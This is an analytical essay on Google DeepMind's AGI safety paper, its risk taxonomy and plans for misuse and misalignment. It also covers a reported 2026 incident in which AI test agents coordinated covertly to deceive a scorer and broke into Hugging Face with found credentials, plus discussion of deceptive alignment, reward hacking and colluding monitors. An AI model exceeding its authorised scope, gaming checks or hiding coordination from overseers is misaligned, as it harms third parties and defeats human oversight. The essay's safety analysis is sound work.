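# The four risk areas in Google DeepMind's AGI safety paper, and why it addresses only misuse and misalignment

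## The paper and its definition of severe harm

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Shah, Irpan and colleagues, is a 145-page plan for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) without doing grave damage to humanity. Thirty researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, wrote the paper, and the laboratory released it on 2 April 2025. AGI has no settled definition, but Google (2025) described it in the paper's announcement as AI that is at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. Shah and colleagues identify four areas of risk (misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks) and offer a technical plan for only the first two. That choice depends heavily on which harms they want the plan to prevent, which they call "severe harm".

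The paper sets out a developer's research agenda, which Shah and colleagues describe as "a roadmap rather than a solution". It covers the work they think a company building the most advanced AI should fund, and does not try to survey the whole field. They favour measures that a company could quickly add to current training methods, in case AGI comes soon. The plan leaves out governance, meaning the laws, standards and agreements that would bind all developers, although they consider it at least as important as the technical work. One company's caution achieves little if a careless competitor races ahead, and they hope the paper will help developers agree on common standards. When the paper came out, the Trump administration and many industry leaders were pushing to reach AGI before China, as Axios reported in *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* (2025).

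Shah and colleagues plan for "Exceptional AGI", the fourth level on a scale that Morris and colleagues published in 2023. A system at this level performs at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Morris and colleagues identified this level as the point where many of the worst risks would probably emerge. Shah and colleagues use it more loosely, as an illustration, because different harms require different abilities and no single level marks the start of the danger.

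Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the nonprofit AI Now Institute, objected to the whole framing, telling the news site TechCrunch that AGI is too loosely defined to be "rigorously evaluated scientifically", as Fortune (2025) reported. A Google spokesperson replied to Fortune that a strict definition is "not central to our argument" and that the same measures can serve under more than one definition. This seems right about much of the plan. The four risk areas differ in matters such as who intends the harm, and Shah and colleagues note that they apply to AI in general. Testing whether a model can carry out a cyberattack doesn't require a definition of AGI either. The reply is weaker for forecasts. The paper considers it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030, and nobody can check that forecast without agreeing on what would count as arrival. The definition of Exceptional AGI narrows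 the question, but whoever runs the check still has to choose the "wide range" of tasks.

### Five assumptions about how AI will develop

The plan rests on five assumptions. The first is that developers will keep to the current paradigm, in which learning and search, using growing amounts of computing power and data, produce more capable systems. The second is that AI will not stop improving when it matches the best humans. The third is that the timeline is uncertain, and short timelines are plausible enough to prepare for. The fourth and fifth shape the safety strategy most directly.

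One is acceleration, the possibility that AI systems take over enough scientific research to speed up the development of better AI systems, which would then take over more of the research, and so on. People would have very little calendar time to notice a new problem and respond. Shah and colleagues conclude that AI would eventually have to do much of the safety work as well.

The other is approximate continuity: general capabilities will not leap ahead while the inputs to them, such as computing power and research effort, grow gradually. This sounds as if it contradicts acceleration, but the two concern different rates. If capability *C* depends on inputs *I*, and inputs depend on time *t*, then

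d*C*/d*t* = (d*C*/d*I*) × (d*I*/d*t*).

The continuity assumption is that the capability gained per unit of input has no sudden spikes. Acceleration can make inputs grow very quickly, so capability could climb steeply within a month and still satisfy the assumption, provided that inputs had climbed steeply too.

Assuming continuity lets Shah and colleagues test their methods on each generation of models, correct what fails, and plan for the next few steps up in scale without defending against an AI of unlimited ability. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Google's Safety Plan*, called the assumption "scary as all hell". Mowshowitz thought some fairly abrupt jumps had already happened, at least as outsiders saw them, between OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and doubted that smooth growth in capability brings smooth changes in behaviour. A slight gain in ability may take a model past the point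 at which a new strategy starts to work, so that a risk which had grown gradually materialises all at once.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. OpenAI was not monitoring the model, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what it could do. Nothing in that account shows that the model's capability grew out of proportion to its inputs, so continuity may well have held. But continuity is useful to a safety plan only if developers can tell how capable their models already are, which OpenAI, a leading developer, failed to do in this case.

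### From severity to precaution

Shah and colleagues define severe harms as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". They deliberately set no numerical threshold. Harms that happen regularly do not count, such as a self-driving car crash, since fatal crashes of ordinary cars happen all the time. Existential risks, which would permanently destroy humanity, clearly do count. They leave it to society to judge whether a harm between these extremes is severe, based on how much risk it will tolerate and what it regards as harm.

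A company has good reason not to set the threshold for severe harm itself, because it would have an interest in setting a high one, which would leave it less to prevent. But the paper contains no procedure for society to set the threshold, and Google DeepMind has to choose in the meantime which risks to work on. Some working idea of the threshold must guide that choice, even if nobody has written it down.

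Whether a harm counts as severe determines which kind of safety strategy applies. For most risks, Shah and colleagues recommend "observe and mitigate". A developer releases a technology in stages, each wider than the last, watches for problems through monitoring, incident reports and bug bounties (payments to outsiders who find flaws), and adds safeguards for the problems that appear. Guessing at safeguards in advance can cost a great deal and achieve nothing. Shah and colleagues cite airline deregulation, which brought large economic benefits without making flying less safe.

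Waiting to observe harm before addressing it makes sense only when people can recover from the first accident, and they can't count on recovering from severe harm. The paper gives the example of the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb in the Second World War. Some of its scientists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They couldn't safely test this in a trial, so they had to rule it out by theoretical analysis before the first test.

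Precaution faces what Shah and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma", a term from the first International AI Safety Report. Developers who act before a danger appears have little evidence to go on, so their measures are more likely to prove useless or even harmful. If they wait for good evidence, they are back to the observe and mitigate approach.

The paper proposes research and safeguards now for risks where it is already foreseeable how a dangerous capability would arise, and defers other risks until more is known. The deferred risks include superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human intelligence, and "goal drift", in which a system's aims change as it learns and reasons in use. Deferral is safe only if the warning comes early enough, so the argument again depends on continuity, and on safety research speeding up along with AI development. In its public announcement, Google DeepMind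 (2025) was less guarded and called for taking even a small possibility of harm seriously and preventing it. Taken literally, that would rule out deferring any of the risks, so the paper's more modest position is easier to defend.

### Hard cases for the definition

Road crashes killed 1.16 million people worldwide in 2025, or about 3,200 a day, according to WHO's *Road deaths fall by 21% globally but stronger action is needed* (2026). The definition excludes these deaths, even though they significantly harm humanity in any ordinary sense of the words, because they result from many small, recurring events. It excludes regular harms of this kind however large the total.

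The paper's use of "severe" makes more sense as a way of sorting harms by how they can be addressed than as a ranking by size. An "observe and mitigate" approach needs evidence, which frequent accidents supply. For example, the WHO found that the global rate of road deaths fell by 21% between 2011 and 2025, although more than a billion vehicles joined the traffic. Governments and engineers could learn from crashes because there were so many of them, though many people died. "Severe" refers to harms that are too dangerous to learn about by experience. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that risks outside their scope are important too, so the term is not a judgment about which harms matter most.

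Even on this reading, a harm could stop counting as severe by becoming regular. If criminals came to use AI every month for attacks that killed thousands of people, those attacks would no longer be severe under the letter of the definition. Shah and colleagues almost certainly don't intend this. The test needs a baseline, such as a date or a state of the world, for judging what is already regular, and the paper doesn't give one.

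Self-driving cars raise a different problem, because many of them may run the same software. A single crash falls below the bar for severe harm. But if one faulty update sent fifty thousand cars off the road in an afternoon, the event as a whole would be unprecedented, even though each crash would be of a familiar kind, and no one would want to wait for it to happen before acting. The word "incident" helps here because it allows all the crashes to count as one event. It fits badly when harm builds up over years and no particular event can be identified as the cause. This problem matters most for slow changes to society.

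### Thresholds with numbers

OpenAI does give figures for severe harm. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines the term as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. This second version of OpenAI's rules for dangerous capabilities came out thirteen days after Google DeepMind's paper.

OpenAI closely tracks a capability only if its risk meets five criteria, one of which is severity. There must also be a plausible path to the harm and a way to measure the capability behind it. The fourth criterion is that the outcome be "net new", meaning that people could not have caused it at that scale or cost with, say, 2021 tools. This provides a baseline, which Shah and colleagues lack. Road deaths far exceed "thousands" a year, but they are excluded because they are not new. AI-assisted massacres would still be new relative to 2021 even if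 they happened every month. The fifth criterion is that the harm be either immediate or impossible to remedy. This resembles the Google DeepMind paper's reasoning for precaution, though the inclusion of harm that is impossible to remedy leaves some room for harm that unfolds slowly.

California's threshold is much lower. Its Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires developers to manage "catastrophic risk". On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how its practices meet this law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework gives the threshold as more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident. The financial figure is at least a hundred times smaller than the one in the *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI uses the phrase "severe harm" in both documents but acknowledges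 that they may define catastrophic risk differently. The phrase therefore has no common meaning across the industry, or even within OpenAI.

OpenAI's higher figure may also change. On 18 August 2026 the company announced that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, most of which dated from 2023, because it no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building, Constantin reported. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, still used the framework's April 2025 update. It placed the Astra model in the "Critical" category for cybersecurity, the first OpenAI model to reach that level.

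The Astra decision also shows that the casualty figure matters little once a framework is running. OpenAI based its judgement on Astra's ability, with the right tools and access, to find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. It had used the figure for deaths and damage earlier, when choosing which capabilities to track. Google DeepMind also ties its safeguards against misuse to capability thresholds, so leaving severe harm unquantified matters less than one might expect.

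Mowshowitz thought that so vague a threshold would not work in a law but was fine in this context. That distinction is sound, because a company has to know in advance whether a law binds it, and a court may later have to decide whether the company complied, whereas a research agenda only has to point people towards the right problems. The vagueness is a bigger problem when the plan leaves out a kind of harm for not being severe enough. An accident that killed five hundred people would exceed California's threshold tenfold but fall short of OpenAI's, and Google DeepMind's definition is too vague to determine whether it would count as severe.

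## The four risk areas and the boundaries between them

Shah and colleagues put two harms in the same risk area if similar mitigations (measures that lower the chance or size of a harm) would work against both, even if the outcomes look quite different. The areas differ mainly in who, if anyone, intends the harm, because stopping a malicious person calls for different measures from stopping an AI that works against its developer. A cyberattack that shuts down a hospital is misuse if a criminal ordered it, but misalignment if an AI knowingly launched it against its developer's wishes.

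*Misuse* occurs when a user intentionally has an AI system cause harm, against the developer's intent. The paper's example is a hacker who gets an AI system's help to attack critical infrastructure. Using a system includes modifying or deploying it, so someone who steals a model and removes its safeguards to attack people with it is also misusing it.

In *misalignment*, the AI knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. For example, it might confidently give answers that it knows are wrong but that pass human checking.

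A *mistake* is a short sequence of AI outputs that directly causes harm, without the AI knowing that it would. In a hypothetical example from Shah and colleagues, an AI agent (a system that takes actions as well as answering questions) runs a power grid. It doesn't know that a transmission line needs maintenance, so it overloads the line and causes a power cut.

*Structural risks* arise when many people, organisations or AI systems interact to cause a harm that changing any one of them would not have prevented. For instance, if everyone came to rely on the same AI assistant for moral decisions, society's values might become fixed without any one user causing it.

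The four risk areas are separated by intent, knowledge and time. Harm is misuse if the user intended it. If the user didn't, it is misalignment when the AI knew about the harm and a mistake when it didn't. Mistakes differ from structural risks because they happen fast enough that the society around the AI stays roughly the same while the AI produces its outputs.

Shah and colleagues state that the four areas can overlap and do not cover every risk. For example, a misaligned AI might recruit a criminal to help it smuggle out its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which would be both misalignment and misuse. For such cases, Shah and colleagues would mainly combine the mitigations for both areas, and they leave any special measures to future work.

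### What an AI "knows"

The line between misalignment and mistakes depends on what it means for an AI to "know" something, and Shah and colleagues use the word very broadly. They count harmful outputs as misalignment if the AI produces them for "intrinsic reasons" that its designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the AI could in principle predict, so it must be present in the system or in its training. The AI doesn't have to be able to put the factor into words, as long as researchers could train a probe, a small program that reads information from a model's internal activity, to detect it. "Extrinsic reasons" are factors in the AI's surroundings that it was not told about.

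If a system disproportionately rejects loan applications from minority groups, the bias counts as misalignment. Some part of the system changes the evaluation according to the applicant's group, so the reason is intrinsic. The system doesn't have to want to discriminate for this to apply. Shah and colleagues compare such cases to unconscious biases, which affect people's behavior even though people may be unable to describe them.

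Suppose an AI makes a joke about death that would normally be funny, but the user is at a funeral and hasn't told the AI. This is a mistake because the harm depends on a fact the AI didn't know. The same goes for an AI that designs a new compound without foreseeing its destructive properties, like ice-nine, the substance in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle* that freezes any water it touches.

This broad notion of knowledge is useful because overseers who knew everything the AI knew when it produced an output, and correctly judged whether to endorse that output, could rule out misalignment by examining the system alone. Shah and colleagues call this "informed oversight". It would expose the biased loan system, but it wouldn't catch the funeral joke or the dangerous compound, because nothing inside the system would reveal the problem.

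The distinction between mistakes and misalignment is less clear when the AI has the information but fails to use it. Shah and colleagues attribute mistakes to a lack of information or capability. Missing information is clearly external to the system, but missing capability looks like a fault in the system. In one of their examples of a mistake, an AI took sarcasm for serious advice and suggested adding glue to pizza to make the cheese stick, even though it had access to the sarcastic text. One way to classify this case would be to probe the model's internal activity. It would be misalignment if that activity represented the text as a joke and the model gave the advice anyway, and a mistake if there was no trace of the joke. But the classification would then depend on methods for reading a model's internals that the paper describes as immature.

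The compound raises a similar problem. A model trained on enough chemistry might contain all the facts needed to infer the danger without having put them together. Whether it could "in principle" have predicted the danger then depends on how much further reasoning one allows it.

### Loss of control and structural risk

The first International AI Safety Report treats loss of control over AI as one risk with several forms, but Shah and colleagues divide those forms among three areas. They count it as misuse if a person deliberately has an AI undermine human control, as misalignment if an AI does so without anyone intending it, and as a structural risk if control slips away passively as people hand over more and more decisions to AI ("gradual disempowerment"). They divide the forms this way because they group risks by mitigation. They expect that guarding against someone who would set an AI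 loose will have more in common with guarding against terrorists who want AI to help them build weapons than with preventing an unintended loss of control. The drawback is that readers must look in two places to learn how the plan deals with loss of control, and will find no plan for the passive form.

The paper also defines structural risk in two slightly different ways. The summary defines it as harm from interactions between multiple parties that would not have been prevented by changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls. The fuller discussion defines it as harm that no human or AI intends, and whose cause lasts long enough that people could in principle counteract it. Gradual disempowerment fits both definitions, but other cases fit only one.

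Suppose thousands of AI trading agents, each designed to sell when prices fall, crash a market within minutes. Changing one agent would not have prevented the crash, so it is a structural risk by the summary's definition. It doesn't meet the other definition because nobody had time to counteract it. The crash isn't clearly a mistake either, since no single agent's outputs directly caused the harm.

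One person's slow over-reliance on an AI is the reverse. Someone asks an assistant for advice on small matters, then on large ones, and after some years can hardly make a decision alone. Nobody intended this and there was plenty of time to stop it, but a change in that one person's behaviour would have prevented it, so it doesn't meet the summary's definition. Shah and colleagues evidently mean to include such cases, because their list of structural problems begins with harms to individuals, such as AI companions that distract people from more genuine relationships.

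Fast failures among many agents and slow dependence on AI need different remedies. An exchange can halt trading automatically when prices fall too fast, but there is no automatic way to stop a habit formed over years. If the aim is to group risks by mitigation, the two probably belong in separate areas.

The scheme does not cover harm that the developer intends, because misuse, misalignment and mistakes are all harms the developer did not want. If a company built an AI to help its leaders seize power, and the AI did as they asked, it would be neither misused nor misaligned in the paper's sense. This would not be a structural risk either, since the company could prevent it by changing its behaviour. The omission is understandable in a developer's own safety plan, because a developer that intended harm would not follow the plan. But it makes misuse a narrower category than it sounds, since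 a customer who causes harm with the developer's approval is not misusing the system.

### A taxonomy of fault

Mowshowitz read the scheme as "kind of a taxonomy of fault". On this reading, the user is to blame for misuse, the AI for misalignment (deliberate harm) and mistakes (accidental harm), and nobody in particular for structural risks. The paper partly supports this reading, since it describes structural risks as harms where no single agent is at fault. Mowshowitz worried that fault is a poor guide to how harms come about, especially in the unfamiliar conditions that advanced AI will create.

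Shah and colleagues group risks by how they can be mitigated rather than by who or what is at fault. The two approaches often put a risk in the same category, but they can differ. Few people would blame a loan-scoring program for its bias, for example, yet Shah and colleagues class the bias as misalignment because its source is in the program or its training, where developers can correct it.

Mowshowitz also found two gaps. One is an individual's gradual loss of agency, which he called the Whispering Earring problem after a short story about an earring that gives its wearer excellent advice. Someone who keeps deferring to such an adviser may end up worse off without any misuse, misalignment or AI mistake. Mowshowitz accepted that this would be a structural risk if it happened across a society of interacting people, but thought the scheme missed the case of a single person. The summary's definition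 of structural risk does leave that case out, but the later definition covers it.

The other gap is human error, where a well-meaning user asks for the wrong thing and the AI does it. Mowshowitz suggested expanding the category of mistakes to include human ones, but the existing definitions, read literally, already cover many of these cases. If the AI did not foresee the harm its outputs caused, it made a mistake. If it saw the error and went ahead, knowing that the developer would not want the result, it was misaligned. His objection is stronger when applied to remedies. A more capable AI should notice more of its users' errors, but this prevents harm only if developers also train it to point them out.

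Mowshowitz did not consider either gap fatal. He thought that if developers solved all four kinds of risk, people could probably survive the remaining risks long enough to fix them. He saw a greater danger in defining the four areas too narrowly.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The four areas apply to harms of any size, so they should cover the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, although it fell far short of severe harm. The most detailed independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts of their work.

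OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets cannot be exploited in that way, which was unintended. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but they shared a store of software packages. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task discovered that it could leave messages in the store by creating folders with words in their names.

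About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board. Within hours they worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into the targets. But they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any flag obtained in the wrong way, so they set out to deceive it. OpenAI had set up no such check. Around 700 agents then attacked Hugging Face, mostly hoping to learn how the scorer worked. They used login credentials that one of them had found exposed on the internet, and got as far as running their own code on Hugging Face's servers and reading private records.

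No user asked for this, so it was not misuse. The instructions told each agent to use only the specified flaw. Misalignment fits much better, even without the paper's broad sense of "knowing". One agent noted in its reasoning that the user had authorised an attack only on the target server. Another recognised that the attack was out of scope and continued: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At least one agent refused to take part, and others held back from particular steps, but METR found none that tried to alert a human. The agents were mistaken about the scorer, and the test's designers had included impossible tasks by accident. Those errors help explain why agents cheated, but the agents still knew they were exceeding their instructions.

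METR also judged that by interacting, the agents reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with a long run. Some of the agents' experiments required one of them to risk failing its own task. For example, to learn about the scorer, some agents planted scripts just before they finished. Each script would send a message to the board when something read the flag file, by which time the agent would have shut down. Other agents recruited volunteers for such experiments and sometimes pressed reluctant ones to go through with them.

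Under the summary's test, the break-in was partly a structural risk if each running copy of a model counts as a system, but not if the model itself does. METR attributed about 95% of the agents in the attack to a single research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and most or all of the rest to GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. Aligning the research model would have removed nearly all the attackers, whereas changing any one of the 700 copies would probably have made little difference. The attack doesn't meet the later definition of structural risk either way, because the agents acted intentionally and the attack lasted only days. Counting by model makes more sense for a developer, which trains the model rather than each copy. On that view, the break-in was misalignment made worse by interaction among copies.

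The paper's measures against misalignment therefore apply. Shah and colleagues recommend treating an AI as an untrusted insider, with limited access and close monitoring. If the package store had kept its users apart, the agents could not have built their message board on it. OpenAI replaced the store on 6 July, after agents gained administrator access. This erased the agents' earlier messages, but about two days later new agents were communicating through the replacement.

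Measures against misuse might have helped as well. OpenAI had turned off GPT-5.6 Sol's cybersecurity filters because the test involved hacking. METR did not assess whether the filters would have prevented the attack, but thought they would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

Monitoring is harder with many agents. A script that reports when a file is read may look harmless in one agent's transcript, and its purpose may be clear only as part of a joint project. The monitor may also share the fault it is looking for. METR had far too much material to read by hand, so it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse it. The model often adopted the perspective of the agent it was reviewing, and METR could not rule out that the model had lied. Shah and colleagues anticipated this danger, writing that a safety argument based on AI monitoring must hold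 even if the monitors collude with the system they are watching.

Addressing the conditions that brought the agents together would also help. Developers could check for impossible tasks before a test begins and give agents a clear way to report a problem. Of the few agents that considered raising the alarm, some saw no way to reach a human.

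## Why misuse and misalignment were kept and mistakes left out

Shah and colleagues plan for misuse and misalignment because both can involve an adversary who works around a developer's safeguards. In misuse the adversary is the user, and in misalignment it is the AI. Ordinary testing protects far better against accidents than against adversaries. If a model fails dangerously in one situation out of a million, it may run for a long time before that situation comes up by chance, but an attacker will search for it. An AI may also look for gaps in the safeguards, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did.

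Societies already have ways of preventing deliberate mass harm, such as police who intercept attacks and prisons that deter them. Shah and colleagues think capable AI could weaken these defences by giving one person the expertise and labour that used to require many willing helpers, and by helping that person avoid detection. For example, someone who can use one car as a weapon today might be able to use a fleet in the future.

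The misalignment risk that most worries Shah and colleagues is "deceptive alignment", in which an AI pursues a long-term goal that it knows its developers don't want, and deliberately disempowers people to achieve it. This requires training to reward some unwanted behaviour, and the AI to generalise from that to a long-term goal and be able to plan. They consider the flawed rewards likely and the planning ability very likely. They are much less sure about the long-term goal, which they rate anywhere from very unlikely to plausible and had not yet observed when they wrote. This wide range, and the lack of figures for any of the risks, make it harder to assess their claim that severe harm from mistakes is "significantly less likely" than from misuse or misalignment.

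DeepMind prioritizes misuse and misalignment over mistakes because they involve an adversary, but that reason doesn't apply to everything it calls misalignment. A biased loan program, for example, is misaligned in DeepMind's sense but isn't trying to outwit anyone. The case for prioritizing misalignment is strongest for AI that hides what it is doing.

### The two plans

A developer trains the model, stores its weights and decides who may use it, so it can act against both misuse and misalignment. For misuse, the plan is to find out whether a model has dangerous capabilities and, if so, to keep them from people who would abuse them. Researchers work out how an attacker could cause severe harm, then use proxy tasks to test whether the model has the abilities the attacker would need. If the model scores below a set threshold, the developer can skip the costly safeguards. Otherwise, the developer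 trains the model to refuse harmful requests, monitors use, limits the riskiest abilities to vetted customers and guards the weights, because a thief could retrain the model to remove its refusals. A "red team" then tries to break these defences. It gets advantages such as full knowledge of how they work, to make up for the greater effort a real attacker might put in. Google DeepMind has written this approach into its rules, the Frontier Safety Framework.

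The plan has two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to train the model with better oversight, using AI to help people judge work they couldn't assess alone. For example, two copies of a model could show a human judge the flaws in each other's answers. Developers would also search for situations in which the model behaves badly and train it on those. The second is to limit the damage if training fails. The AI gets only the access it needs, while a low-compute monitor checks its outputs and passes suspicious ones to a more capable monitor. Research on reading models' internals could eventually strengthen both.

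Neither plan is sure to work. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that blocking misuse of one company's model achieves little if attackers can switch to a competitor's. Mowshowitz doubted that developers could keep bad actors from getting access, and expected AI-assisted oversight to break down at some level of capability. But these are reasons to work harder on the two problems, and Mowshowitz thought it fine for the paper to concentrate on them.

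### The argument about mistakes

Developers have tools against mistakes too, so Shah and colleagues need a different reason for leaving them out. They argue that mistakes are unlikely to cause severe harm:

1. A mistake has no adversary behind it, so nobody is trying to defeat the safeguards.
2. Safety engineering, such as testing and backup systems, has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely.
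3. The same practices should work about as well for mistakes by AI.
4. Where people already defend against adversaries, those defences should stop accidents as well.
5. Mistakes come from a lack of capability or information, and developers are already making AI more capable.

Mowshowitz accepted this reasoning, since without an intelligent adversary, people can use their own intelligence and the AI's to fix the problem.

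Shah and colleagues admit two exceptions. The first is that an AI doing original research might develop a harmful technology without realising the danger. Their example is "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life. Scientists have already warned about it, but if they hadn't, an AI might have created it. The second is military use, where the stakes are extreme and competition may push commanders to deploy AI despite the risks.

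They propose three remedies besides making AI more capable. The simplest is to keep AI out of settings where a few wrong actions could be catastrophic. They note that the leaders of the United States and China have affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Developers can also add a "shield", a system that checks whether each action is safe before the AI carries it out, as engineers did for an AI that cooled a data centre. Finally, developers can deploy AI in stages, starting where errors do little damage, as makers of self-driving cars have done.

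These remedies work poorly for the research exception. A shield can block a dangerous compound only if it can recognise the danger, which the AI failed to do. Staged deployment relies on small failures coming before large ones, but a single discovery may be irreversible. Keeping AI out of such research would prevent the accident but give up some of the benefits that Shah and colleagues most want from AGI. The exception also weakens the hope that greater capability will solve the problem, because a more capable AI can make more dangerous discoveries.

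### Speed, scale and shared errors

The human safety record is weaker evidence for AI than it first appears, because people usually work slowly enough for someone to notice an error before it spreads. Shah and colleagues themselves expect supervision to become harder "at machine scale and speed". They also suggest that AI with human-level abilities, running much faster and in far greater numbers, could achieve results qualitatively beyond what humans accomplish. If so, its accidents may also be of a new kind.

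Making more decisions raises the total risk of catastrophe even if AI is no more error-prone than people. Suppose one important decision in a billion goes catastrophically wrong. A million important decisions a year would lead to a catastrophe about once in a thousand years, while a billion would lead to about one a year. The error rate per decision would have to fall to keep the total risk the same.

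Safety engineering also relies on independent checks. If two reviewers each miss one dangerous plan in a hundred, and their errors are unrelated, both will miss only one in ten thousand. Two copies of the same model may miss the same plans, in which case the second review adds almost nothing. This is a particular problem for shields that are AI models.

Defences against adversaries do protect against some accidents. A power grid that can survive a hacker in control of a substation can probably survive an AI that mismanages it. Limiting an AI's access also limits the damage it can do by accident. But a filter for malicious requests won't block an honest request that leads to an accident, and a monitor with no record that a transmission line needs repair won't flag an AI for overloading it.

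Greater capability helps prevent mistakes, especially if it leads an AI to notice what it doesn't know and ask, but it can't supply facts that nobody recorded. Shah and colleagues point out that doctors often pass on key information verbally, so an AI that sees only digital records may decide badly. They also warn that when an AI splits a large job into parts, concerns about one part may not reach the level where it makes the overall decision. They compare this to the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, in which senior managers did not take concerns from lower levels seriously enough. People will also give more capable AI longer and more consequential tasks, so the total harm from mistakes could grow even as the error rate on each task falls.

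### How capable models fail

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether AI fails by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by behaving inconsistently. Four of the five researchers worked at Anthropic, which develops Claude, or in its fellowship programme. In summer 2025 they tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 models. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, software repair, and questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected.

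They collected at least 30 attempts at each task and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from that average. "Error-incoherence" is variance divided by error. It is 0 if the model always fails in the same way, and gets closer to 1 as inconsistency accounts for more of the error.

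The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became. Even among attempts at the same question, longer ones were more incoherent, though about as accurate. Model size had a mixed effect. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. In a blog post about the work, Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of goals nobody trained the AI to have. They gave the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, causing a meltdown.

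This suggests that accidents deserve more attention than Shah and colleagues give them, but it also supports their faith in safety engineering, because errors that vary at random are easier to catch. When Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers over groups of up to 32 attempts, variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. Averaging is less useful for an agent acting in the world, because it usually can't undo one attempt and try again. Hägele and colleagues also cite research finding that more capable models make more similar errors, so a different model may not be an independent check.

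The blogger RobertM objected in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that error-incoherence doesn't mean incoherence in the ordinary sense. A superintelligent AI that almost never erred could score as highly incoherent and still be able to dominate humanity. The formula for software repair makes the problem clear. If a model passes a single software test with probability *p*, its error is 1 − *p*, its squared bias is (1 − *p*)² and its variance is *p*(1 − *p*). Therefore

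error-incoherence = *p*(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*) = *p*.

A model that fails the test in 3 of 30 runs scores 0.9, whether it failed by accident or sabotaged the code. Bias is just as ambiguous, since a model that lacks a fact may give the same wrong answer every time. The measure therefore can't distinguish mistakes from misalignment in the sense Shah and colleagues use.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for the result on reasoning length. A long chain of reasoning may be able to justify more of the available answers than a short one, whichever model produces it. The correlation would then come from the questions rather than from how models fail.

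The researchers agreed they had overstated some implications, especially for superintelligence, and revised the blog post. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author, still defended the main finding. He argued that an AI whose unwanted goals vary between copies is less dangerous than one that pursues the same goal every time, and that a deceptive AI would show up as bias because it would keep reaching the same unwanted outcome. That is plausible for a plot that needs long cooperation, but the agents' inconsistency did not protect Hugging Face.

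The study measures what kinds of errors models make, but provides little evidence about which errors cause the most harm. Accidents could make up most failures while rarer, deliberate ones cause most of the severe harm. Hägele and colleagues also recommend more attention to "reward hacking", in which an AI exploits flaws in how it is scored during training. Shah and colleagues already treat reward hacking as a source of misalignment, so the findings give little reason to take effort away from misalignment.

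### The school strike in Minab

The military exception may already have an example. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, missiles hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Most of the dead were children. A preliminary US assessment found the United States at fault, an official told Michigan Public (2026). Just Security also reported that missile fragments were consistent with the Tomahawk, a cruise missile that no country in the conflict other than the United States is known to operate. By late October, the Pentagon had not published its inquiry.

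The US military used AI widely to choose targets in the campaign. Senior officials said the military relied on the Maven Smart System, Klare (2026) reported in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Maven, made by the US software company Palantir, combines intelligence and helps officers plan strikes. The system, which included Claude, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

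Maven's part in this strike is less certain. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that the cause was probably human error and unlikely to be new technology. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. In September, US media reported that Pentagon investigators blamed flawed intelligence, outdated images and over-reliance on AI. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix) gave details from those reports in *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026). The military had listed the site as a military facility years earlier. By 2018, commercial satellite images showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database. Some staff at US Central Command, which ran the operation, expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent information.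 Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

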